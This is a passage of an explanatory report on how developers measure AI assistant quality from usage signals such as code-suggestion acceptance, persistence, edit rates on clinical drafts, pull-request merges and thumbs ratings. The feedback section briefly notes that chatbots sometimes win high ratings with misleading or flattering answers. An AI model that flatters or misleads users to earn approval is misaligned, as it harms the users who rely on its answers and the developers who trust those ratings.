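Ziegler and colleagues give Copilot's acceptance rate as 27 per cent, while the table gives 26. The higher figure matches a pooled rate, which divides total acceptances by total suggestions and so gives heavy users more weight. The table averages each user's own rate. The difference is small here, but it can be large when heavy and light users behave differently.

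Persistence also depends on how long after acceptance it is measured. For the average Copilot user, 64 per cent of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46 per cent after ten minutes. The share that was at least mostly unchanged fell less, from 86 to 76 per cent, so many of the edits were small. A longer wait isn't always better, because a programmer who rewrites a suggestion the next day may have changed the plan for the program rather than found a fault in the suggestion.

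Fuzzy persistence treats small edits as unimportant. This makes sense when a programmer renames a variable, but a one-character edit from "<" to "<=" can fix a serious bug.

### How product design changes the rate

A developer can raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 suggestions in the invented log each had only a 10 per cent chance of acceptance. If the assistant hides them, the programmers lose about 40 suggestions they would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30 to 43 per cent (about 260 out of 600), although the model is no better and contributes less code. Acceptances per opportunity fall from 15 to 13 per cent. Hiding the suggestions may still be worthwhile, since it spares the programmers about 360 they would have rejected.

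Ziegler and colleagues warn that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the parts one after the other would also inflate the rate. In the original log, the 300 accepted suggestions would become 600 accepted halves. The 700 rejections would stay at 700 if the assistant offered the second half only after the programmer accepted the first. The acceptance rate would rise to 600 out of 1,300, or 46 per cent. Acceptance frequency would double, but the number of accepted characters would not change. Ziegler and colleagues therefore consider acceptance rate useful for comparing small changes to a model, but less valid when the developer also changes how the product works.

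Even the meaning of "shown" varies. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeCompose, an assistant that Meta built for its own programmers. The researchers counted a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the programmer had time to read it. If 200 of the suggestions in the invented log had disappeared sooner without being accepted, this rule would raise the acceptance rate from 30 to 37.5 per cent.

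Under Meta's rule, programmers accepted 22 per cent of suggestions, but accepted suggestions supplied 8 per cent of the characters in their code, excluding large pastes and reorganisations of existing code. The two figures aren't interchangeable because one is a share of suggestions and the other a share of code.

The definition of "accepted" matters even more. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, studied Lightspeed, a coding assistant from Red Hat and IBM for Ansible, a language for automating the management of computer systems. The user describes a task in a line of plain English, and Lightspeed suggests the code, about six lines on average. People who used the service on more than one day accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9 per cent. They later deleted 7,436 of the accepted suggestions and changed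 at least half of the code in each of another 2,713.

Sahoo and colleagues proposed a "strong acceptance" rate. A suggestion counts only if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it and doesn't change its critical parts. In Ansible, the critical part is the module name, which determines what the task does. By this definition, 30,483 suggestions qualified, or 49.1 per cent of those shown.

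Even the lower figure is well above Copilot's 27 per cent, but the comparison is weak evidence of which model was better. Lightspeed's users asked for a suggestion by describing a task, while Copilot showed suggestions automatically. Sahoo and colleagues also left out 6,786 people who used Lightspeed on only one day, some of whom may have stopped because the suggestions were poor.

Strong acceptance excludes suggestions that users accepted and then deleted. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some users accepted suggestions because the grey text was hard to review, then deleted them after a closer look. But strong acceptance also counts some suggestions with the right module as rejections. In 346 of the 1,710 cases where users edited a module's name, they replaced its full name with a shorter form.

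### Languages, working hours and habits

Acceptance varies with the programming language. In the comparison that Sahoo and colleagues compiled, Copilot's rates were 31.4 per cent for JavaScript, 30.8 for Python and 26.3 for TypeScript. At Meta, the rates ranged from 17 per cent for Rust to 22 per cent for Python and Hack, a language Meta uses widely. Some of this variation may reflect differences in quality, since a model can be better at one language than another. But the overall rate also changes with the mix of languages. If Copilot's suggestions were split evenly between TypeScript and JavaScript, the overall rate would be 28.9 per cent. If JavaScript's share then grew to 80 per cent, the rate would rise to 30.4 with no change in the model.

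Acceptance rates also vary with the time of week. Copilot users in the United States accepted 23.5 per cent of suggestions at weekends, 23 per cent on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2 per cent during working hours. When Ziegler and colleagues modelled individual users, the time itself made little difference, but users accepted more suggestions at the times when they usually programmed. The weekly pattern therefore seems to come mainly from who is programming, and perhaps from what they are working on. If GitHub released an update on a Friday evening and compared the weekend with the days before, acceptance could rise by about two percentage points even if the update did nothing. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions run at the same time.

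Acceptance also depends on individual habits. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 programmers at a large technology company over six months. Acceptance was more likely for programmers and projects with a higher acceptance rate over the previous week, and for programmers who received suggestions at longer intervals. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the preceding code, the time of day and whether it was a workday made no significant difference.

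The result for workdays doesn't necessarily contradict the Copilot study. Jiang and colleagues counted a feature as significant only if the difference was also large enough to matter in practice. For workdays, a yes-or-no feature, the share had to differ by at least 14.7 percentage points between accepted and rejected suggestions. An effect as small as Copilot's weekly pattern would not have met that threshold.

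Jiang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. None of its 12 inputs described the text of that suggestion. Its predictions were 92.2 per cent accurate on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right half the time. The two most useful inputs were the programmer's code editor version and past acceptance rate.

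The editor version partly reflects quality, because each version tended to go with a particular version of the model. Accepted suggestions came from older editor versions, which the company attributed to software libraries changing faster than the model's training data. Past acceptance is also ambiguous, since a programmer may have accepted often out of habit or because the model suited their work. Still, a developer can't treat differences in acceptance between two groups of programmers as differences in quality without accounting for their habits.

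Jiang and colleagues propose using such predictions to hide suggestions that a programmer would probably reject. In the test set that kept the natural mix of accepted and rejected suggestions, programmers had accepted about one in ten. If the assistant had shown only the suggestions that the network expected them to accept, the acceptance rate would have been 86 per cent, but the programmers would not have seen 14 per cent of the suggestions they had accepted. Jiang and colleagues tested the network on past logs rather than in live use, where hiding so many suggestions might change how people behave.

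### From accepted suggestions to retained characters

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke.

GitHub now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters. Suppose two models make the same number of suggestions. Programmers accept 400 from the first, at 15 characters each, and keep all 6,000 characters. They accept only 250 from the second, but these average 60 characters, of which programmers keep 50, or 12,500 in total. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but the second contributes about twice as much lasting code.

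GitHub reports that a newer completion model increased accepted-and-retained characters by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. It does not give the underlying rates or say how long a character must remain in the code to count as retained. Despite the change of measure, it remains unclear which signal best reflects usefulness, because in the 2022 study the acceptance rate correlated more strongly than persistence with how productive programmers felt.

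Counting characters has the opposite weakness to counting suggestions, because long-winded code scores higher than a short solution to the same problem. GitHub also tracks the share of completions shown, which would help reveal whether acceptance rose because suggestions were hidden.

### Edit distance and translation edit rate

After accepting a draft of an email, translation or medical note, users often edit it and can rewrite most of it before sending or saving it, so developers compare the draft with the final text. The edit rate is usually the edit distance between them divided by the length of one of the two texts.

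The edit rate depends on the unit counted and the length of the text. Suppose the retailer's assistant writes "The refund deadline is 14 days" and the clerk changes 14 to 30. The edit changes one of six words, or 17 per cent, but two of 30 characters, or 7 per cent. In a 100-word email, the same edit would change only 1 per cent of the words, although the wrong deadline would matter just as much to the customer.

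Word order causes a different problem. To turn "please return the item within 30 days" into "within 30 days please return the item", ordinary edit distance requires three deletions and three insertions. With seven words in the sentence, that gives an edit rate of 86 per cent. Translation edit rate, which machine translation researchers introduced in 2006, also allows an editor to move a run of words as a single edit:

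translation edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) / words in the reference translation.

The same change now counts as one move in seven words, or 14 per cent.

The reference for an edit rate can be an independent human translation or a corrected version of the machine's own output. With an independent translation, a good machine translation can score badly just because the human chose different words. A corrected version avoids this, because the rate reflects only the changes the editor made. The rate still doesn't measure the editor's effort, since an editor may spend five minutes checking a legal term and then leave it as it was.

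### Use and editing of clinical drafts

In a five-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in 2023, GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages, and clinicians could start with the draft or with a blank reply. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, counted a draft as used whenever a clinician clicked to start with it, regardless of how much the clinician then kept. Mean use per clinician was 20 per cent. It ranged from 11 per cent among primary care nurses to 44 per cent among primary care pharmacists, but those groups had only four and eight members.

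The usage rate depends heavily on how it is averaged. Clinicians had an average of 59.4 drafts available and used 8.6 of them, a pooled rate of about 14 per cent. This is lower than the 20 per cent average of individual clinicians' rates because clinicians with more drafts tended to use a smaller share of them. Including replies for which no draft was available would lower the pooled rate to about 11 per cent. The 20 per cent figure describes a typical clinician's behaviour, while the pooled rates are more useful for estimating how many replies the tool affects.

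Use was apparently much higher in a 16-week pilot at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen in 2024. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that clinicians started from the draft in 58 per cent of 919 replies. This is a pooled rate, so Stanford's 14 per cent is the closer comparison. The Dutch clinicians had to complete an online course before using the tool, which may have selected for people keen to try it. Among specialties with at least 50 replies, use ranged from 21 per cent in oncology to 95 per cent in neurology.

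By the researchers' measure, only 43 per cent of the replies that began with a draft, or about a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. Clinicians spent a median of 100 seconds writing when they kept less than a tenth, 74 seconds when they kept more, and 88 seconds when they started with a blank reply. A count of clicks on "start with draft" can therefore include drafts that saved no time.

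The one-tenth cutoff also depends heavily on how the researchers measured overlap. They used BLEU-1, which is based on the share of words in one text that also appear in the other. They also calculated ROUGE-1, which they interpret as the share of the draft's words that appear in the final reply. Replies below the BLEU-1 cutoff had a median ROUGE-1 of 58 per cent, which suggests that clinicians kept far more of the draft than the BLEU-1 scores imply. But replies that began blank had a median ROUGE-1 of 16 per cent, because any two answers to the same patient will share some words. A one-tenth cutoff on ROUGE-1 would have counted at least half of the replies that began blank as using the draft.

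Edit rates for clinical notes are similarly hard to interpret. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They changed a median of 9.0 per cent of words and left 14.9 per cent of notes unedited, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). An unedited note may be accurate, or the physician may have missed its errors.

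Because of technical problems, the software's vendor could supply this measure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes (12.7 per cent). Family practice and internal medicine accounted for 97 per cent of the 960, and three specialties in the pilot had none. Individual physicians changed an average of between 1.9 and 69.3 per cent of words. The median is therefore a poor guide to the whole pilot, especially for specialties such as ear, nose and throat medicine, where physicians changed a median of 34.4 per cent of words in the 21 notes with data.

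The vendor divided the number of word edits by the length of the final note, so cutting words raises the rate more than adding the same number. A physician who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words has an edit rate of 200 per cent, while one who expands a 100-word draft to 300 words has a rate of 67 per cent, although each made 200 word edits.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures or orders appeared in 40.0 per cent of the passages, symptoms in 30.3 per cent and medication in 27.3 per cent. Only about 7 per cent contained changes of tone or expressed certainty, and a passage could fall into several categories. These percentages don't show how often the drafts were wrong, because the study included only notes that clinicians had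 edited, and some edits added detail rather than correcting a mistake.

Their examples show that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. One clinician substituted two words to correct the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". Shortening "right arm" to "R arm" substitutes one word without changing the meaning. Adding "likely" before "due to" also counts as one edit, but it makes a stated cause tentative. A simple edit rate counts every word equally, unlike the translators' error marking described earlier, which gives serious mistakes more weight.

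## Does an accepted output mean a good output?

Acceptance is evidence of quality only to the extent that users accept good outputs more often than bad ones. Suppose the retailer's assistant writes 1,000 drafts, the clerks accept 760 of them, and the senior colleague later checks all 1,000 against the returns policy.

| | Good drafts | Bad drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 640 | 120 | 760 |
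| Rejected | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the accepted drafts, 84 per cent are good, but so are 80 per cent of all drafts, so a clerk's approval adds very little. Two thirds of the rejected drafts are good as well. The general rule is

odds that an accepted output is good = odds that any output is good × (share of good outputs accepted / share of bad outputs accepted).

Here the clerks accept 80 per cent of good drafts and 60 per cent of bad ones, so acceptance raises the odds that a draft is good from 4:1 to about 5.3:1. If the clerks looked up the refund deadline every time and accepted only 10 per cent of the bad drafts, the odds would rise to 32:1, and 97 per cent of accepted drafts would be good. The acceptance rate would fall from 76 to 66 per cent, and a manager who saw only that rate might think the assistant had become worse.

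### Why users accept bad outputs and reject good ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists who studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s described two kinds of mistake, which were following wrong advice from the machine and overlooking something because the machine gave no alert. A clerk might send a wrong deadline because it is worded confidently in the draft, or forget to offer a free return label because the draft doesn't include one.

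A clerk who doesn't trust the assistant at all may still send a draft she doubts if checking the policy takes two minutes and she has 40 emails left. The log records the same click as it does for a clerk who trusts the assistant. A warning about AI errors might help the trusting clerk, but the rushed one needs fewer emails or a link to the right page of the policy.

Clerks also reject drafts that have nothing wrong with them. One may dislike the assistant's cheerful greetings, and another may have already decided what to write. Programmers may likewise reject a correct suggestion because it appears while they are thinking about something else.

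Users sometimes leave an output unused because they didn't need one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4 per cent of the AI drafts. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 per cent that received no response. If a usage rate includes those messages, even a perfect draft counts as unused when nobody needs to reply. Draft quality probably mattered too, since use rose from 12 to 20 per cent after changes to the prompts.

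*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of this kind of tool. In one, 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts about as highly as human replies for information quality and considered similar shares of the two usable. But in three live trials in the review, including the Stanford pilot, clinicians used only 12 to 20 per cent of drafts, although use later rose to 35.8 per cent in one. The trials took place in different hospitals, so they don't isolate the cause of the low use, but low use alone is weak evidence that the drafts were bad.

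### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether acceptance of GitHub Copilot's code suggestions reflects the suggestions' value by asking users how productive they felt. They emailed 17,420 people who were using a free preview and had agreed to receive messages. They could match 2,047 responses, about 12 per cent of the number emailed, to usage records. Respondents rated 12 statements on a five-point scale, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers.

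Acceptance rate correlated with this average at 0.24, more strongly than any other usage measure. In a simple linear model, it accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in perceived productivity (0.24 squared). Persistence over long periods generally correlated less strongly than persistence over short ones.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that accepted code eventually becomes just part of the program, so users no longer attribute later changes to Copilot. If so, persistence could be a worse measure of how people feel about the tool but still a better measure of code quality. The study can't settle this because it didn't measure code quality.

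The correlation is also across users rather than individual suggestions. People who accept a larger share of suggestions tend to feel more productive, but this could be because enthusiastic people both accept more and give higher ratings. The respondents chose to answer the survey, and their acceptance rate was slightly higher than that of Copilot users overall.

A more basic problem is that feeling productive may not mean working faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared the two in a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's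 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. But the tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers reported the times themselves, usually while recording their screens.

Programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up AI-written code. In the analysed screen recordings, they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The researchers did not test whether programmers who accepted more were faster, so the trial has no result directly comparable to the 0.24 correlation. But it does cast doubt on judging acceptance rates by perceived productivity.

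The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. One likely reason for the misjudgment is that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never learns how long it would have taken by hand.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than its finding that AI slowed programmers down. That finding applied to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who knew their large projects very well, and METR suspected it might not hold more widely.

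A second experiment, which began in August 2025, gave different but less reliable results. METR (2026) estimated in February that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. It estimated that 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long either group took.

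METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report the time they spent on each task.

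The follow-up therefore weakens any claim that AI still slows experienced programmers down, but it doesn't restore confidence in their estimates. In a May survey report, METR (2026) still described people's difficulty answering complex numerical questions accurately as the most severe problem with such surveys.

### What a merge certifies

A coding agent can complete a whole programming task and submit the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project's code. Someone with authority over the project then merges the changes into the main code, asks for improvements or closes the request. Merging should be stronger evidence of quality than accepting a line of code, because before a merge another person often reviews the work and automated tests often run.

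A maintainer can also catch problems that make code unfit to merge even when it passes a benchmark's tests. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that, in some of the trial's projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core function of a task right. But the agents typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Those agents date from early 2025, so how often their code had these problems is weak evidence about current agents.

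Merge decisions also depend on who submits the work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and AI agents and found that, for both groups, the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a pull request was merged. Earlier studies had reported lower merge rates for AI-generated pull requests than for human ones. Worse code may partly explain the difference, but maintainers may also trust some submitters more than others, and established contributors may choose more suitable tasks.

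Merge speed is just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from each of the five agents studied merged faster on average than human ones. Those from four of the five also received more comments, which suggests that reviewers were checking them. OpenAI's Codex had the fastest merges and the fewest comments of the five, possibly because people gave it simpler tasks.

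Other projects show much less visible scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Of these requests, 67.5 per cent came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership received faster approval and less scrutiny than core project members, which is the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

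Review was more common in the code repositories of 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that some very prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

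The most detailed evidence comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of its commercial AI coding tools, and by the end of the period about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

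| Measure | Earlier level | Level by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Some of the increase in output may not have come from AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 46 per cent increase.

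The merge rate barely changed despite the large increase in output, but He and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that quality held up, because the review process had changed too. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. By the end, about 79 per cent of pull requests had no written comment from a human reviewer.

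The merge rate can stay constant while quality falls sharply. Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests are bad, and reviewers merge 95 per cent of the good ones and half of the bad ones. They merge about 91 in total, of which 5 are bad. Now suppose 20 of every 100 are bad, and overworked reviewers still merge 95 per cent of the good ones but also merge three quarters of the bad ones. They merge 91 again, but 15 of those are bad.

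Events after a merge are therefore more informative. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have risen if reviewers had let through many more serious faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository over the next 7 or 14 days. The differences were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, neither statistically significant.

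He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. But the researchers also estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, which could indicate a drop in quality. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new AI-written ones.

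A merge shows that someone authorized to approve the change, or an automated process acting for them, allowed it into the project. If the project requires tests, a merge normally also shows that they passed. It doesn't show that a person read the code closely, that the code works in real use, or that the next programmer can maintain it.

### Planted errors in patient replies

Usage logs rarely show how often users accept bad outputs, because nobody has labelled the bad ones. Researchers can measure this by giving people outputs with known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues did this. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each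 draft before sending it.

On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician corrected all four. The average physician would therefore have sent about 2.7 faulty replies out of 18, compared with 4 without review. Yet 90 per cent of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 per cent said they were safe to use.

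These results fit automation bias but don't prove it was the cause. The physicians may have lacked the time or knowledge to spot some errors, and they might have made similar mistakes when writing replies themselves. They may also be more careful with real patients. The exact miss rate is uncertain because the study had 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, and it depends on how obvious the errors were.

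Clinicians edit most drafts in live use. In one trial reviewed by Hu and colleagues, they used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no change. But a clinician can edit a draft without finding its mistakes, for example by rewriting the greeting and missing a wrong dose.

Clinicians can also do the reverse and correct the medical content while keeping the pleasantries. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from a 2023 trial in San Diego. One draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee but advised an examination before any X-ray. Another draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a drug. The physician kept most of the friendly text but replaced the offer with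 a question about side effects, a change whose importance would not show up in a count of retained words.

In that trial, physicians spent 21.8 per cent more time reading before they began a reply when they had AI drafts, while their writing time did not change significantly. The extra reading may have included careful checking, but the drafts also gave them more to read.

Missed errors can be serious. In another study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, cancer specialists judged that about 7 per cent of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The researchers invented the patient messages, so this isn't an estimate of harm in ordinary use.

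### Does clinician review remove errors from notes?

There is also evidence that human review works well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI software for writing clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016.

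Most of that improvement came from professional transcriptionists, who corrected the speech recognition software's text of each dictation before the physician reviewed and signed the note. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcription of the recording.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
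| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed about 91 per cent of the significant errors, and the number then fell by about half between their version and the signed note. The physicians' review was still useful, and they caught a higher share of errors than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, but the tasks were very different. A physician reviewing a dictated note knows what they meant to say, and speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". An AI-drafted reply can be fluent and plausible while giving wrong advice.

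Current AI scribes also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that 1.47 per cent of sentences in AI-written notes contain invented material, while the notes omit relevant content from 3.45 per cent of sentences in the transcript. Omissions may be especially hard to notice because the clinician has to remember what is missing. If the clinician doesn't, the note goes into the record unedited and looks like a success.

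Doctors also differ in how often they correct their notes. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes. Of these, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all the notes, and 16 per cent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The answers are self-reported and don't show whether the doctors who made few corrections had better notes or checked them less.

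### When acceptance is informative

Acceptance is most informative to a developer when the user can easily check the output. A programmer can see at a glance whether a suggested closing bracket is right, but a doctor may have to search years of records to confirm one sentence in a reply. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they can't read has no direct way to judge it. If they accept good and bad translations equally often, the ratio in the formula is 1 and acceptance provides no evidence about accuracy.

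The user also needs a reason to check. A programmer who accepts faulty code in a personal project will have to fix it, but one who submits it to someone else's project may leave the fix to the maintainers. The retailer's clerk may be judged by how many emails she sends, while the customer is the one harmed by a wrong deadline. Responsibility helps only if the person also has time to check. A physician is responsible for a signed note but may still approve it quickly at the end of a long day.

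Quick feedback lets users learn which outputs to trust. If code fails a test within a minute, the programmer can reject similar suggestions in future. But a patient who receives poor advice may get worse weeks later and see a different doctor, so the first doctor never learns of the mistake. In METR's first trial, programmers could find out fairly soon whether their code worked, but they had no such feedback on whether AI had saved time. Even when an acceptance rate is a good guide to whether code works, the tool's developer still needs to measure separately whether the tool makes programmers faster.

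## What do thumbs, votes and follow-up messages reveal, and what do they miss?

Thumbs, votes and follow-up messages show developers what some users thought of an answer more directly than acceptance does. But few users give feedback, and those who do can't report faults they don't notice. They also sometimes give high ratings to answers that mislead or flatter them.

### Who gives feedback?

Even people who use a tool for their daily work rarely rate it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant in Google's internal code editor. The 372 programmers in their sample sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, on 0.6 per cent of messages and in 2 per cent of conversations.

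Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. Hearts were concentrated in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and users often added one to end a conversation warmly. So a model that became better at explaining tax forms might gain few hearts. Users also tended not to give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones.

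A low response rate matters more when the people who respond are not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates two reasons why they may not be. Some topics attract more feedback than others, and dissatisfied users may respond more often than satisfied ones. A developer can correct for topics by weighting each one by its share of traffic, as audits do when they sample risky cases more heavily.

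The second bias is harder to correct, because the ratings don't show how much more often dissatisfied users respond. The relationship is

odds that a user is dissatisfied = odds that a rating is negative / (response rate of dissatisfied users / response rate of satisfied users).

Suppose 60 per cent of ratings are negative. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, 60 per cent of users are dissatisfied. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to do so, only 13 per cent are dissatisfied, because dividing the odds of 1.5 to 1 by ten gives 0.15 to 1. The simulation assumes, without measurement, that this ratio of response rates is at most ten to one. To measure it, a developer would have to survey a random sample of users and get most of them to answer.

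### What follow-up messages add

Users who never click a thumb may still reveal their opinion in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and treated that tone as a judgement of the previous answer. Programmers often paste in error messages, which the model wrongly classified as negative. The researchers therefore had a model extract the programmer's own words from the messages marked negative, and then classified those words again.

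This method found a positive or negative reaction in about 8 per cent of messages, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. About 7 per cent of messages were negative and 1 per cent positive. This is not the ratio of the assistant's failures to its successes, because programmers have to write again if they need a better answer but can get back to work without replying if they are satisfied.

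Two of the researchers checked 50 messages from each category, and the automatic labels matched theirs in 75 per cent of cases. The match was 85 per cent for negative messages, 75 per cent for neutral ones and 69 per cent for positive ones. About three quarters of all messages were labelled neutral, so if a quarter of those labels were wrong, the method missed more reactions than it found.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, where users' later messages often contain negative feedback but rarely positive feedback. The requests that led to positive feedback were also slightly more toxic, according to an automated measure, so some users may have been thanking the chatbot for help it should have refused to give. Such feedback is also a noisy signal for training.

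A user who complains may still be satisfied overall. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compares written comments with satisfaction scores in two user surveys. Positive comments were a good sign of high satisfaction, but many users who gave high scores also left negative comments, probably because they hoped the developer would fix a specific problem. Negative comments are therefore more useful for finding faults than for estimating how many users are satisfied.

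Silence is even more ambiguous. In Google's logs, about a third of conversations ended after a single message from the programmer. The log looks the same whether the answer solved the problem or the programmer gave up, asked a colleague or copied faulty code without noticing.

### Failures without a complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how many failures go unreported. They used WildChat, a dataset of conversations that users let researchers publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. After removing immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial material, they randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge them.

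The judge tagged 63 per cent of the conversations as containing a failure. Of these failures, 79 per cent were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of them. Another 12 per cent were visible, because the user complained, corrected the chatbot or repeated the request. The remaining 9 per cent were mixed, because the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for overt signs would catch 12 per cent of failures. Flagging the mixed conversations too would raise the figure to 21 per cent, but the system would miss some of the problems in them.

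The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends without resolving the user's problem and the user doesn't complain. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a "confidence trap", the user accepts a confident but wrong answer.

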